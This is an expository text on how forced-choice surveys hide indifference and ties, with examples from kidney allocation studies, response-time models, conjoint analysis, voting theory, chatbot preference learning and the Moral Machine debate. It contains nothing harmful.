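Ties that come from principle may not depend on the gap. Suppose 20 of the 30 people who tied A and B believe that nobody should rank patients, and so would have tied any other pair. The remaining 80 people split 45 to 25 with 10 ties, and fitting only their answers raises the Rao–Kupper gap from 0.45 to 0.52. The original estimate was lower because the fit counted the 20 objections to ranking as evidence that the two patients were close.

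People whose only objection is to judging patients by their drinking will choose a tie whenever patients differ in just that respect, whether by one drink or by ten. A model will give drinking a weight near zero, which predicts their answers well but makes their objection look like indifference.

A researcher can test the assumption by estimating utilities from the picks alone and checking whether ties become rarer as the gap in utility widens. She leaves the ties out of the estimate because fitting them would shrink the estimated gaps for pairs with many ties. If the share of ties stays flat or rises as the gap widens, she needs a model in which ties depend on something other than the size of the gap. McElfresh and colleagues built several such models of indecision for their kidney surveys.

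### Choosing a treatment

The right way to treat ties depends on what the researcher wants to know, as Bradley stresses. He cites a proof that dropping ties gives the most powerful test of whether people favour one of two products, but adds that a company estimating its market share must consider other factors.

| Aim or situation | Treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether the people who choose favour A or B | Drop the ties | A clear result may describe only a small minority |
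| Measuring the average lean of everyone, counting ties as neutral | Half a vote to each side | Cautious people look indifferent |
| Fitting a scale when ties become rarer as gaps widen | Davidson, or Rao–Kupper if the answers are graded | One tie setting may not suit every pair |
| A few people give most of the ties | Rao–Kupper with personal thresholds | Needs many answers from each person |
| Ties cluster on certain attributes, whatever the gap | Model the ties separately from the utilities | Needs evidence about why people tie |

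If the treatments put different options in the lead, or give exchange rates that differ severalfold, the researcher should report the results of each. She should also publish the number of picks and ties for every pair.

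## Recovering missing indifference from data already collected

A researcher can't use models with ties if her survey never let anyone report one. She may still find signs of indifference if her data include repeated questions, the position of each option on the screen, or the time each answer took. If these signs are too weak, she can run a small second survey that adds a "no preference" answer.

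### Repeated questions

Respondents who choose at random change their answers about half the time when they see the same pair again, so a reversal rate of 10 percent suggests that about 20 percent of respondents are choosing at random. This estimate is too high if some people reverse because they pressed the wrong button or changed their minds.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their attributes shuffled. The researchers intended three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. They ran the study twice and analysed the 19 people in the first run and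 the 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

In the larger study, people chose their usual patient at least 99 percent of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86 to 88 percent on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people always gave their usual answer on all six pairs. In the smaller study, the figures for the three harder pairs were 90 to 95 percent.

An average of 86 percent could mean that some participants flip coins and the rest always choose the same patient. In 20 coin flips, whichever patient comes up more often gets about 59 percent of the choices on average, so about a third of participants would have to be flipping coins. Or everyone might have a preference and go against it 14 percent of the time. The standard deviation of participants' scores would be nearly 20 points under the first explanation and about 8 under the second. It was actually 14, so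 the truth is probably somewhere in between.

Accidental choices explain little of this instability. In the larger study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Closeness in utility was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that people were less stable on controversial pairs when the two patients had similar utilities. Answers that went against a person's usual choice also took longer (on one pair, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1). The number of attributes that differed mattered less, since people were 99 percent stable on an easy pair that differed in all five.

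The researchers suggest that some of these people may be indifferent between two closely matched patients, and so choose differently each time without changing their strategy. But a random utility model predicts the same pattern for people with slight preferences and noisy judgement.

Timing gives some evidence about changes of mind. Someone who flips coins is as inconsistent within an hour as over two weeks, while someone who changes her mind is more likely to reverse after a long gap. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated six kidney pairs twice per session with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.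 Some people relied on fewer attributes over time, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why people change.

Interviews can distinguish indifference from a change of mind. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant while explaining their reasons. Another participant gave each patient points, then struggled to choose when the totals were equal. A survey would record a reversal the same way in either case.

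Repeating the choice also fails to identify people who break ties by a rule, as most of Slovic's students did, so many people may lack a preference even when the reversal rate is low.

### Swapping the sides

If a survey repeats a pair with the two patients on opposite sides of the screen, it can catch one of these rules.

| How the respondent chooses | Pair repeated with the same sides | Pair repeated with the sides swapped |
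|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | Same patient | Same patient |
| Flips a coin | Changes half the time | Changes half the time |
| Always presses the left button | Same patient | Always changes |
| Always picks the lighter drinker | Same patient | Same patient |

Most surveys ask each person about a pair only once, but many randomise which option appears on the left. The researcher can compare the people who saw A on the left with those who saw A on the right. In the earlier example, 15 percent prefer A, 5 percent prefer B and 80 percent have no preference. If everyone with no preference presses the left button, A gets 95 percent of the picks when it is on the left and 15 percent when it is on the right. The difference of 80 points is the share of people who follow position, and the 15 percent who pick A when it is on the right are those who prefer it.

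This method works only if the file records where each option appeared and people with a preference ignore position. If people with slight preferences also lean towards the left, the difference in A's share between the two positions overstates the share of people with no preference. If some people favour the left and others the right, their picks partly cancel out and the difference understates that share. If people with no preference choose at random, there is no difference, and A gets 55 percent on either side.

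The test also misses people who follow a cue in the options themselves (last row of the table). Researchers who give forced choices to language models also swap the order of the options, and their results have the same limitation.

### Response times

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can recover response times from time stamps, even in experiments not designed to study them. These times are useful because people usually decide faster when the options are further apart. For example, they take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close.

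Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model. While a person thinks, her evidence wanders at random but drifts towards the option with the higher utility, and it drifts faster when the difference in utility is larger. She answers when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option. If r is the difference in utility and a is the distance from the starting point to either boundary, the average decision time is

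a × tanh(a × r) / r,

as Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, explain. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The average time is longest, at a², when the two utilities are equal. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with log-odds of 2 × a × r.

Response times could therefore distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Both split 50–50 between the options, but with a = 1, indifferent people take 1 unit of time to choose on average, while people with a utility difference of 2 in either direction take 0.48.

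Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, show that researchers can learn from response times without assuming this model. They assume only that larger differences in utility produce faster answers. Without response times, a majority for A does not prove that A has the higher average utility, because 60 people might slightly prefer A while 40 strongly prefer B. In that case, the picks for B should be faster.

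Let p be the share of picks that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A's and B's picks that people have made by time t. The choices and times reveal that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) at every time t.

The method reveals a preference for A only if A's count never falls behind B's when we count the picks in the order in which people finished. If the picks split evenly and the times for A and B have the same distribution, the method reveals indifference. The method measures the average preference, so a population split evenly between people who prefer A and people who prefer B can also meet this condition.

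The condition can detect a misleading majority. Suppose the 20 people with a preference in the running example answer within five seconds, while the other 80 hesitate and then follow a cue that favours B. A leads by 15 to 5 after five seconds, but the final count is 85 to 15 for B. Neither patient leads throughout, so the response times don't reveal a preference, whereas a Bradley–Terry model would put B far ahead. But if the 80 follow the cue immediately, B leads from the start and the method reports a preference for B.

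Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, adapt the method to surveys in which each person answers once. In a representative British sample, it contradicted a significant result based on choices alone for almost 40 percent of the questions. They suspect that people gave socially acceptable answers in several of these cases. The contradictions do not prove that the conclusions drawn from response times were right. The researchers had validated the method on questions with a correct or expected answer, such as which of two lines is longer, and these differ from moral dilemmas.

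Other methods use response times to estimate the utilities themselves. When everyone picks A, choices alone give no finite estimate of the utility difference, but response times can. With a = 1, picks that take half as long as an indifferent choice imply a difference of about 1.9, and those that take a quarter as long imply about 4. Sawarni and colleagues prove that response times improve the estimates most when utility differences are large, though they assume that everyone has the same utilities.

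In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. They prove that researchers can recover a population's average utilities even if each anonymous person makes only one choice, as long as everyone has the same boundary. They tested this on choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Their estimate matched the average of the participants' individual weights slightly better than Bradley–Terry's did, with a similarity score of 0.998 out of 1 compared with about 0.994.

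The shared boundary is a strong assumption because some people are more cautious than others. Suppose a cautious person has a boundary of 1.5 and a utility difference of 1 in favour of A. She picks A 95 percent of the time but takes 1.36 units on average, longer than an indifferent person with a boundary of 1. A researcher who ignores caution would wrongly conclude that she is the one with no preference. Comparing each person's time with her own times on easy pairs would help, if she has answered enough of them.

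Moral discomfort can also make response times a poor guide to preference. A respondent may be certain that a parent of two should get the kidney and still be slow to press a button that denies it to someone else. Another may find the patients incomparable and respond just as slowly after one of them gains an extra month of life, so his response times make him look indifferent. Someone who objects to ranking patients may quickly press any button to reach the next page, which makes her appear to have a strong preference.

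Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that when one option is plainly better, people may answer quickly even if the difference in utility is small, but they argue that their model is general enough to allow for this. Two patients who differ only by one weekly drink are probably such a pair. Response times may therefore also fail to detect the cue that repeated questions and swapped sides miss.

In the kidney data from Boerstler and colleagues, people who took longer on a controversial pair tended to give less stable answers to it, but the correlation was weak (−0.16).

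### A warning from psychophysics

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has the same problem even though its experiments can repeat a question hundreds of times. In a typical experiment, a person hears two tones and must say which was louder, guessing if unsure. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that such data cannot separate what people perceive from how they guess when undecided.

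Two hypothetical listeners judge which of two tones is louder, and their impressions of the difference have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One listener is unbiased but undecided whenever the difference seems smaller than 0.5, and then always says "first". The other is never undecided, but the first tone always sounds 0.5 louder to her than it is. When the tones are equally loud, both listeners say "first" 69 percent of the time. They also say "first" equally often at every other difference in loudness, so no number of two-answer trials can distinguish them.

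When "can't tell" is allowed as a third answer, the first listener says "first" 31 percent of the time, "second" 31 percent and "can't tell" 38 percent. The second listener still says "first" 69 percent of the time and "second" 31 percent. The third answer therefore separates a habit of guessing from a difference in hearing, provided that people use it when they are undecided.

Averaging over both orders, as many researchers do, does not solve the problem. Suppose one tone is louder by 1 unit. The first listener picks it 93 percent of the time when it comes first and 69 percent when it comes second, for an average of 81 percent. Without the guessing habit and the undecided range, she would pick it 84 percent of the time in either order, so averaging makes her hearing seem worse than it is. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana say that order effects make pooled data uninterpretable.

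Not everyone accepts that people have an undecided range. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared the indecision model with a simpler one in which a biased person shifts a single boundary between the two answers. The simpler model did better in 18 of 19 sets of biased judgements, on a score that penalises extra parameters. But the comparison used two-answer data, in which a shifted boundary and a guessing habit can look exactly alike, so the simpler model had an advantage.

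### A small second survey

If the existing data are not enough to identify indifference, a researcher can repeat some of the questions with "no preference" as a third answer. She needs new respondents from the same population, and the wording should otherwise stay the same.

Suppose 70 percent of people picked patient A in the original survey. That result alone allows the share who prefer A, s_A, to be anything from 0 to 70 percent. The researcher then asks 400 new people, and 200 pick A, 100 pick B and 100 say they have no preference. This puts the share with no preference, s_0, at 25 percent. The bounds from the earlier section then put s_A between 45 and 70 percent and the share who prefer B, s_B, between 5 and 30 percent, so more people must prefer A than B. The margin of error for s_0 is about 4 points, but even if the true figure is 29 percent, at least 41 percent prefer A and at most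 30 percent prefer B.

The new survey also lets us estimate the tie-breaking share, t. If half of the population prefers A and a quarter has no preference, the other 20 points of A's original 70 percent came from people with no preference, so t = 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. With 400 respondents and a large original survey, the margin of error puts t between about 0.64 and 0.96, which excludes the 0.50 expected if people with no preference chose at random.

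For this pair, the researcher could just use the new answers. The estimates are more useful for the other pairs in the original survey, of which there may be thousands. But because tie-breaking shares vary so much between attributes, the second survey should include pairs that differ in each important attribute, and she should apply its results only to similar pairs.

The bounds also depend on people with no preference pressing the third button. If only half of them do, the true s_0 is 50 percent. Then s_A could be as low as 20 percent and s_B as high as 30 percent, so the researcher can no longer be sure that A is ahead. A's lead is certain here only if s_0 is below 40 percent, and she should report that threshold alongside her estimate of 25 percent.

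## Combining many people's answers

Suppose 20 out of 100 people prefer policy A, 30 prefer policy B and 50 have no preference. When those 50 have to choose, 35 pick A and 15 pick B, so the tie-breaking share is 0.70. A wins the forced vote by 55 to 45. If the ballot also offers "no preference", B leads A by 30 to 20, and "no preference" gets 50.

### What a fair rule should do

| Treatment of the 50 | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
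|---|---|---|---|
| Make them choose | 55 | 45 | A |
| Leave them out | 20 | 30 | B |
| Give half a vote to each side | 45 | 55 | B |
| Count them as votes for a coin flip | 20 | 30 | Coin flip, with 50 votes |

With two options, leaving out people who have no preference and splitting their votes evenly always produce the same winner, because splitting adds the same number of votes to each side. Only the percentage margin changes. B has 60 percent of the votes if these people are left out and 55 percent if their votes are split, which would matter if a policy needed a three-fifths majority.

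The argument for both treatments is strong if the 50 people are indifferent. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule among the people who have a preference is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a deadlock. A coin flip could also be wasteful. In the earlier example, flipping a coin between the trees and the playground would have given Anna a 50 percent chance of losing the trees, and nobody would have gained.

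The case for a coin flip is stronger if people want one. Suppose the flip competes against each policy in turn, and people who prefer one policy rank the flip between the two. The 20 supporters of A would rather have a flip than B, and the 30 supporters of B would rather have B than a flip. The flip therefore beats B if more than 10 of the other 50 people favour it and the rest have no preference between the flip and B. If all 50 favour it, it beats B by 70 to 30 and A by 80 to 20. But people who are merely indifferent between A and B have no reason to favour the flip, and if all 50 are like this, B wins. To choose a fair rule, the researcher therefore needs to know both how many people have no preference and how many of them want a lottery.

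Most studies of forced choices never reach this question, because their methods of aggregation have no place for a tie.

### The average marginal component effect

Political scientists often run conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two candidates whose attributes the researcher has drawn at random. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed summarising the answers with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the probability that people pick an option when one of its attributes changes, taken over all other attributes and all respondents. If the researcher draws every attribute independently, she can estimate the AMCE of being a woman by simple subtraction:

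AMCE = share of female candidates picked − share of male candidates picked.

The opponent is also random and may be a woman. The AMCE therefore compares how often women and men win against the same mix of opponents, which is different from how often a woman beats a man.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, argue that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority preference, although political scientists often read it as that preference. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters who rank four kinds of candidate.

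| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but if all four kinds of candidate are equally common, the AMCE of being a woman is +5 percentage points. Voters 1 to 3 choose by party first and consider gender only between candidates of the same party, so being a woman lowers a candidate's chance of getting their vote by 25 points. Voters 4 and 5 choose by gender first, so being a woman raises the chance by 50 points. The average over the five voters is (3 × −25 + 2 × 50)/5 = 5.

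The AMCE mixes how many people favour an attribute with how strongly they favour it. Strength here means how often the attribute determines a person's choice, which is not necessarily how much they care about it.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but consider this mixture useful. They point out that the AMCE measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever the structure of people's preferences. The example has four possible contests between a woman and a man. Men win three of them by 3 to 2, and the Republican woman beats the Democratic man by 5 to 0. Women therefore lose most of the contests but get 11 of the 20 votes.

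The defenders also argue that counting how many people prefer an attribute can exaggerate its importance. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if the candidates were otherwise identical, but candidates almost always differ in other ways. The AMCE of right-handedness would be close to zero, which is the right result for predicting elections.

This also answers part of the problem with forced ties. If people use an attribute only to break ties, the AMCE gives it little weight as long as ties are rare. But how rare they are depends on how the researcher designs the survey. Suppose respondents always give the kidney to the patient who would gain more years. When the years are equal, they have no preference, but they pick the lighter drinker because they have to choose. If the survey uses two equally common values for years gained and two for drinking, the AMCE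 of lighter drinking is 25 percentage points. With ten equally common values for years gained, ties are much rarer and the AMCE falls to 5 points. If respondents broke ties by flipping a coin, the AMCE would be zero in both surveys.

The reply about vote shares also assumes that everyone has to vote. A forced survey of the 100 people in the first example predicts that A will get 55 percent of the vote. If people with no preference stay at home, A will get 40 percent. A hospital that wants to know whether drinking should count against a patient needs to find out how many people think drinking is relevant, rather than predict a vote share. The AMCE's defenders agree that it does not measure how many people think this.

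### One model for each voter

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that makes decisions from people's forced choices. They used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, who worked on both the website and the system, described the website's original purpose as purely descriptive. The system used each answer as evidence of how that person would vote in other dilemmas.

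The researchers fitted a separate version of Thurstone's model to each voter. In each model, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of 23 features, including whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 types of character, such as girls, elderly women and dogs. They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one. When the car faces a dilemma, the system uses the average weights to calculate the utility of each outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest utility.

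Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in the averaged model, the outcome with the highest utility is a winner under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. This last step therefore needs no debate about which of these rules to use. The proof works because averaging has already replaced 1.3 million different people with a single set of weights plus random noise, which removes the conflicts in values that can lead voting rules to produce different winners.

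To check how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared the averaged model's decisions with those of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of those with ten. The average is therefore a good summary of the fitted models, but this comparison doesn't test whether the models describe the voters correctly. In simulations with 10 features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter chose the right winner 84.3 percent of the time. The Moral Machine data have more features (23) and fewer answers per voter (about 14). With more weights than answers, some set of weights will usually reproduce all of a voter's picks. This is complete separation again, so the size of the weights depends on a penalty or on when the computer stops searching.

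A voter who thinks the car should ignore age may still have to choose between sparing a girl and sparing an elderly woman. If she picks at random and spares the girl, her model will probably give girls more weight than elderly women. If she always spares the young because she needs some way to decide, her model will be the same as that of someone who believes the young should come first. She might instead choose whichever outcome doesn't require the car to swerve. None of the 23 features records whether the car swerves, so her model can only fit her choices to the characters who happened to be on each side.

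Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel much of the noise from careless answers. Random picks should cancel, but the effect of a shared tie-breaking rule won't. They also mention later work that improves predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution. With so few answers per voter, someone who wants age ignored may then be assigned a weight on age that comes mostly from other people's answers.

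The problem would remain even if the system knew every voter's weights exactly. Suppose 60 of 100 voters give youth a weight of zero and the other 40 give it a weight of 0.5. The average is 0.2, so whenever two outcomes differ only in age, the car will spare the younger person, although a majority wanted age to make no difference. Averaging treats a weight of zero as an abstention on age, but these voters meant it as a vote against using age at all. To bring the average down to zero, each of the 60 would need a weight of −0.33, which means answering as if they preferred to spare the old.

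The median weight in this example is zero, so using the median would respect the majority. Another solution is to let people vote first on which features the system may use. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves doubt whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. They suggest adding ethical or legal principles over time and using the averaged model only where those principles do not determine the choice.

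Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. Suppose two voters favour the older patient 70 percent of the time, and a third has no preference but follows a rule of picking the younger one and does so 95 percent of the time. In Thurstone's model their weights on youth are −0.52, −0.52 and 1.64, so the average favours the younger patient only because of the voter who has no preference.

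### One model for everybody

Researchers who train chatbots usually fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair of options is compared equally often, such a model ranks the options by Borda count, the average share of picks each option gets against the others. This follows because the fitted model's predicted total number of picks for each option equals the actual total.

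Under Borda count, the order of two options can depend on which other options are in the survey. This example adapts one from Noothigattu and colleagues. Half of the respondents rank five policies in the order A, C, D, B, E, and the other half rank them B, E, A, C, D. Respondents split evenly between A and B, but everyone prefers A to both C and D, while E is the only policy that everyone ranks below B. A therefore gets 75 percent of the picks in its comparisons and B gets 62.5 percent, so the fitted scale puts A higher. If the researcher removes C and D from the survey, A gets 50 percent and B gets 75 percent, so the order reverses even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

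Borda count reflects strength of preference only through the number of options ranked between two others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The information slightly inconveniences them and is very valuable to the minority who need it, but a model fitted to everyone's choices ranks it below other content. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. If 80 students choose other content and 20 choose the grant information, the recorded choices are the same whether the information matters a great deal to the 20 or hardly at all.

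The proof that links the model to Borda count allows for people who value two options equally, but assumes that they split evenly between them. If they follow a shared cue instead, the model still ranks the options by these people's picks, so the cue can reverse the order, as it did in the earlier kidney example.

A 50–50 split between policies A and B also hides disagreement that other comparisons could reveal. Suppose almost everyone prefers policy C to policy D. In one population, people are indifferent between A and B and rank both between C and D. In another, half rank A above C and B below D, and the other half do the reverse. The single fitted scale puts A and B level, between C and D, in both populations. But people in the first population nearly always choose C over A and A over D, while people in the second split evenly on both comparisons.

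Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of pattern in a method that gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data. When the researchers combined the data without recording which question the raters had answered, the figure fell to 53 percent, revealing that the comparisons followed different standards.

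However, it can't always detect why people's picks vary. If people find A incomparable with both C and D and flip a coin each time, they will split evenly on both comparisons, just as the divided population does. So a wide range of utilities may mean that people disagree about A or that they can't rank it.

### Ballots with ties and gaps

Voting theorists have less trouble with ties in people's preferences, because many voting rules need only the number of people on each side of a comparison. Zwicker, in *The voters' paradox*, subtracts the number of people who prefer y to x from the number who prefer x to y. A person with no preference adds to neither number, so any rule that uses only these differences can handle ties without further assumptions.

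Borda count needs a convention for ties when people rank several options at once. With three options, a full ranking gives 2 points to the top option, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last. If someone puts A first and ties B with C, B and C can each get half a point, the average of the two places they share. This is the same as giving each half a vote in the comparison between B and C. Another convention gives options tied at the bottom no points. Suppose 6 people put A first and tie the others, while 5 people rank B first, C second and A last. If tied options share points, B beats A by 13 to 12. If they get none, A beats B by 12 to 10.

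Incomparability creates a harder problem. A voter may prefer C to A but be unable to compare B with either of them. She can't record this by ranking B equal to both, because C and A would then be equal to each other. She can record it on a ballot that lists each pair separately, leaving blank the two pairs that include B. But if the counting rule gives half a vote to each option in a blank pair, C gets 1.5 points, B gets 1 and A gets 0.5, which places B midway between C and A even though she didn't rank it there.

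Another approach is to consider every way of filling in the missing preferences. Theorists call an option a possible winner if it wins under at least one of them, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them. In the example with 100 people, A could finish with anything from 20 to 70 votes, so both policies are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner. If only 8 people had no preference and B led the rest by 55 to 37, B would be a necessary winner. This approach makes sense if people are undecided because they lack information and may form a preference later, but less sense if they know the facts and still find the options incomparable.

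Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that common training methods can make a chatbot give only the answer that most people prefer. They propose that it instead offer several answers and let each user choose. With k answers, the best possible guarantee is a probability of k/(k + 1) that a user will prefer at least one of them to any single rival answer, or two-thirds when there are two answers. To meet that guarantee with two answers, the chatbot must be able to produce any answer that is the favourite of more than a third of users.

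A hospital with one kidney can't offer both outcomes, but it can choose between them by lottery. Cai and Zheng describe what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. It sets the options' probabilities so that, on average, at least as many people prefer the option it picks to any given alternative as prefer the alternative. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each option gets a probability of one-third. With only two options, though, a maximal lottery always chooses the one with more supporters. In the example with 100 people, it would choose A after a forced vote and B if people with no preference could say so, even though some of the 100 may have wanted a coin flip.

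## Driverless cars: the Moral Machine and the option to treat lives equally

The Moral Machine, the website whose data Noothigattu and colleagues used for their voting system, asked visitors which of two groups a driverless car should kill. Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore who was in each group. When two psychologists offered a similar answer in their own survey, it was the most common response to seven of the eight questions.

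### Nine dimensions and two buttons

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016 and described it in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Each dilemma has two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. Each picture shows which characters would die. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

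Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered six comparisons, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, fit or less fit, higher or lower social status, and women or men. Three more features varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

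The researchers summarised the answers with an AMCE for each of these nine dimensions. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine. The largest effects were for sparing humans over pets (58 percentage points), more lives over fewer (51) and the young over the old (49). Obeying the law and having a higher social status each had an effect of 35 points. The other effects were much smaller: 16 points for being fit, 12 for being a woman, 10 for being a pedestrian and 6 for staying on course. In dilemmas with women on one side and men on the other, an effect of 12 points means that visitors spared the women 56 percent of the time.

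Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for discussions of machine ethics, even if policymakers did not adopt them. They also warned that the website's visitors had chosen to take part and might not represent their countries.

### Adding a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the forced-choice format made respondents appear to want people treated unequally. Asking whether a car should kill men or women presupposes that the car should distinguish between them.

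The main study recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble each country's population, and kept the 2,352 who passed its attention checks. It left out pets and asked about the Moral Machine's other eight dimensions one at a time. A randomly chosen 1,129 participants had to say which of two groups cars should kill to save the other. The remaining 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

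The table shows results for three of the questions. The last column gives the tie-breaking share, assuming the two sets of participants had the same views.

| Comparison | Saved the first group when forced | Saved the first group with a third option | Chose equal treatment | Share of these who would save the first group if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% | at most 2.1% | 97.9% | 87–90% |
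| Children or elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 96% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% | almost 100% |

Since 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when they could, at most 2.1 percent can have preferred saving women. At least 85.6 of the 87.7 percentage points for saving women in the forced choice therefore came from people who would have chosen equal treatment if they could. When forced, these people mostly chose to save women, at a rate close to the 82 percent that Erlandsson and colleagues found among people who had declared women and men equal.

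A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would put women 1.96 above men and children 3.20 above elderly people, so gender would seem to matter about three-fifths as much as age. When people could also choose to treat the lives equally, at least ten times as many wanted to save children as wanted to save women.

Bigman and Gray report that their forced answers closely match the Moral Machine's results, and both favour the same groups. But 87.7 percent of their participants chose to save women, compared with 56 percent of the Moral Machine's decisions. The two outcomes in a Moral Machine dilemma always differed in something besides gender, such as which group was in the car's path, so visitors could decide on that basis instead. Participants answering Bigman and Gray's forced question could use only gender to decide.

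Choosing equal treatment does not prove that someone has no preference between the two groups. Some people may rank equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last, just as a patient who refuses two treatments may still prefer one of them. The 2.1 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of people who prefer saving women to treating both groups equally. That is the more useful figure for a car's designer, because the car can ignore gender.

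The answers about numbers show that the third option was also ambiguous. About 40 percent of people said that cars should treat the lives of larger and smaller groups equally, yet almost everyone saved the larger group when forced to choose. Someone who thinks every life counts the same has a good reason to save five people instead of one. She might choose "equally" to express that belief, even though she would be appalled by a car programmed to ignore how many people it killed.

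### Two follow-up studies

Bigman and Gray worried that people liked the third option because it was the only one that did not mention killing. In their second study, they asked 843 Americans from an online panel the same questions but reworded the third option to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent).

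Other features divided people more. A narrow majority, 53.1 percent, wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote supplementary results in which 61.1 percent chose to ignore age, 38.8 percent chose to save the young, and hardly anyone chose to save the old. If a researcher drops the people who chose to ignore age, almost everyone left favors the young, even though most participants did not want age to count. 81.6 percent wanted to save the larger number of people, and 17.9 percent chose the third option.

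In the third study, 993 Americans said which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9 percent chose the first car.

This was also a forced choice, and it grouped all the personal features together. Participants who wanted a car to spare children, but not to favour executives over homeless people, could not choose that option. The 89.9 percent therefore doesn't show that nine in ten people want cars to ignore age, and the second study suggests the true figure is much lower.

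Bigman and Gray also ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between Black and white victims. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars.

### What the Moral Machine's authors replied

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accepted that their visitors could not explicitly say that a feature should not count. But they objected to the wording of the new option in the first study, arguing that it sounded more attractive because only the other two answers contained the word "kill". They suggested it would be equally accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

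After the rewording in the second study, the share of equality answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age, it fell from 77.3 to 61.1 percent. Some of the drop may come from the change in participants, from British and American samples in the first study to a convenience sample of Americans in the second. The wording clearly matters for age and numbers, but it can't account for the result on gender, where the share of equality answers fell by only about five points.

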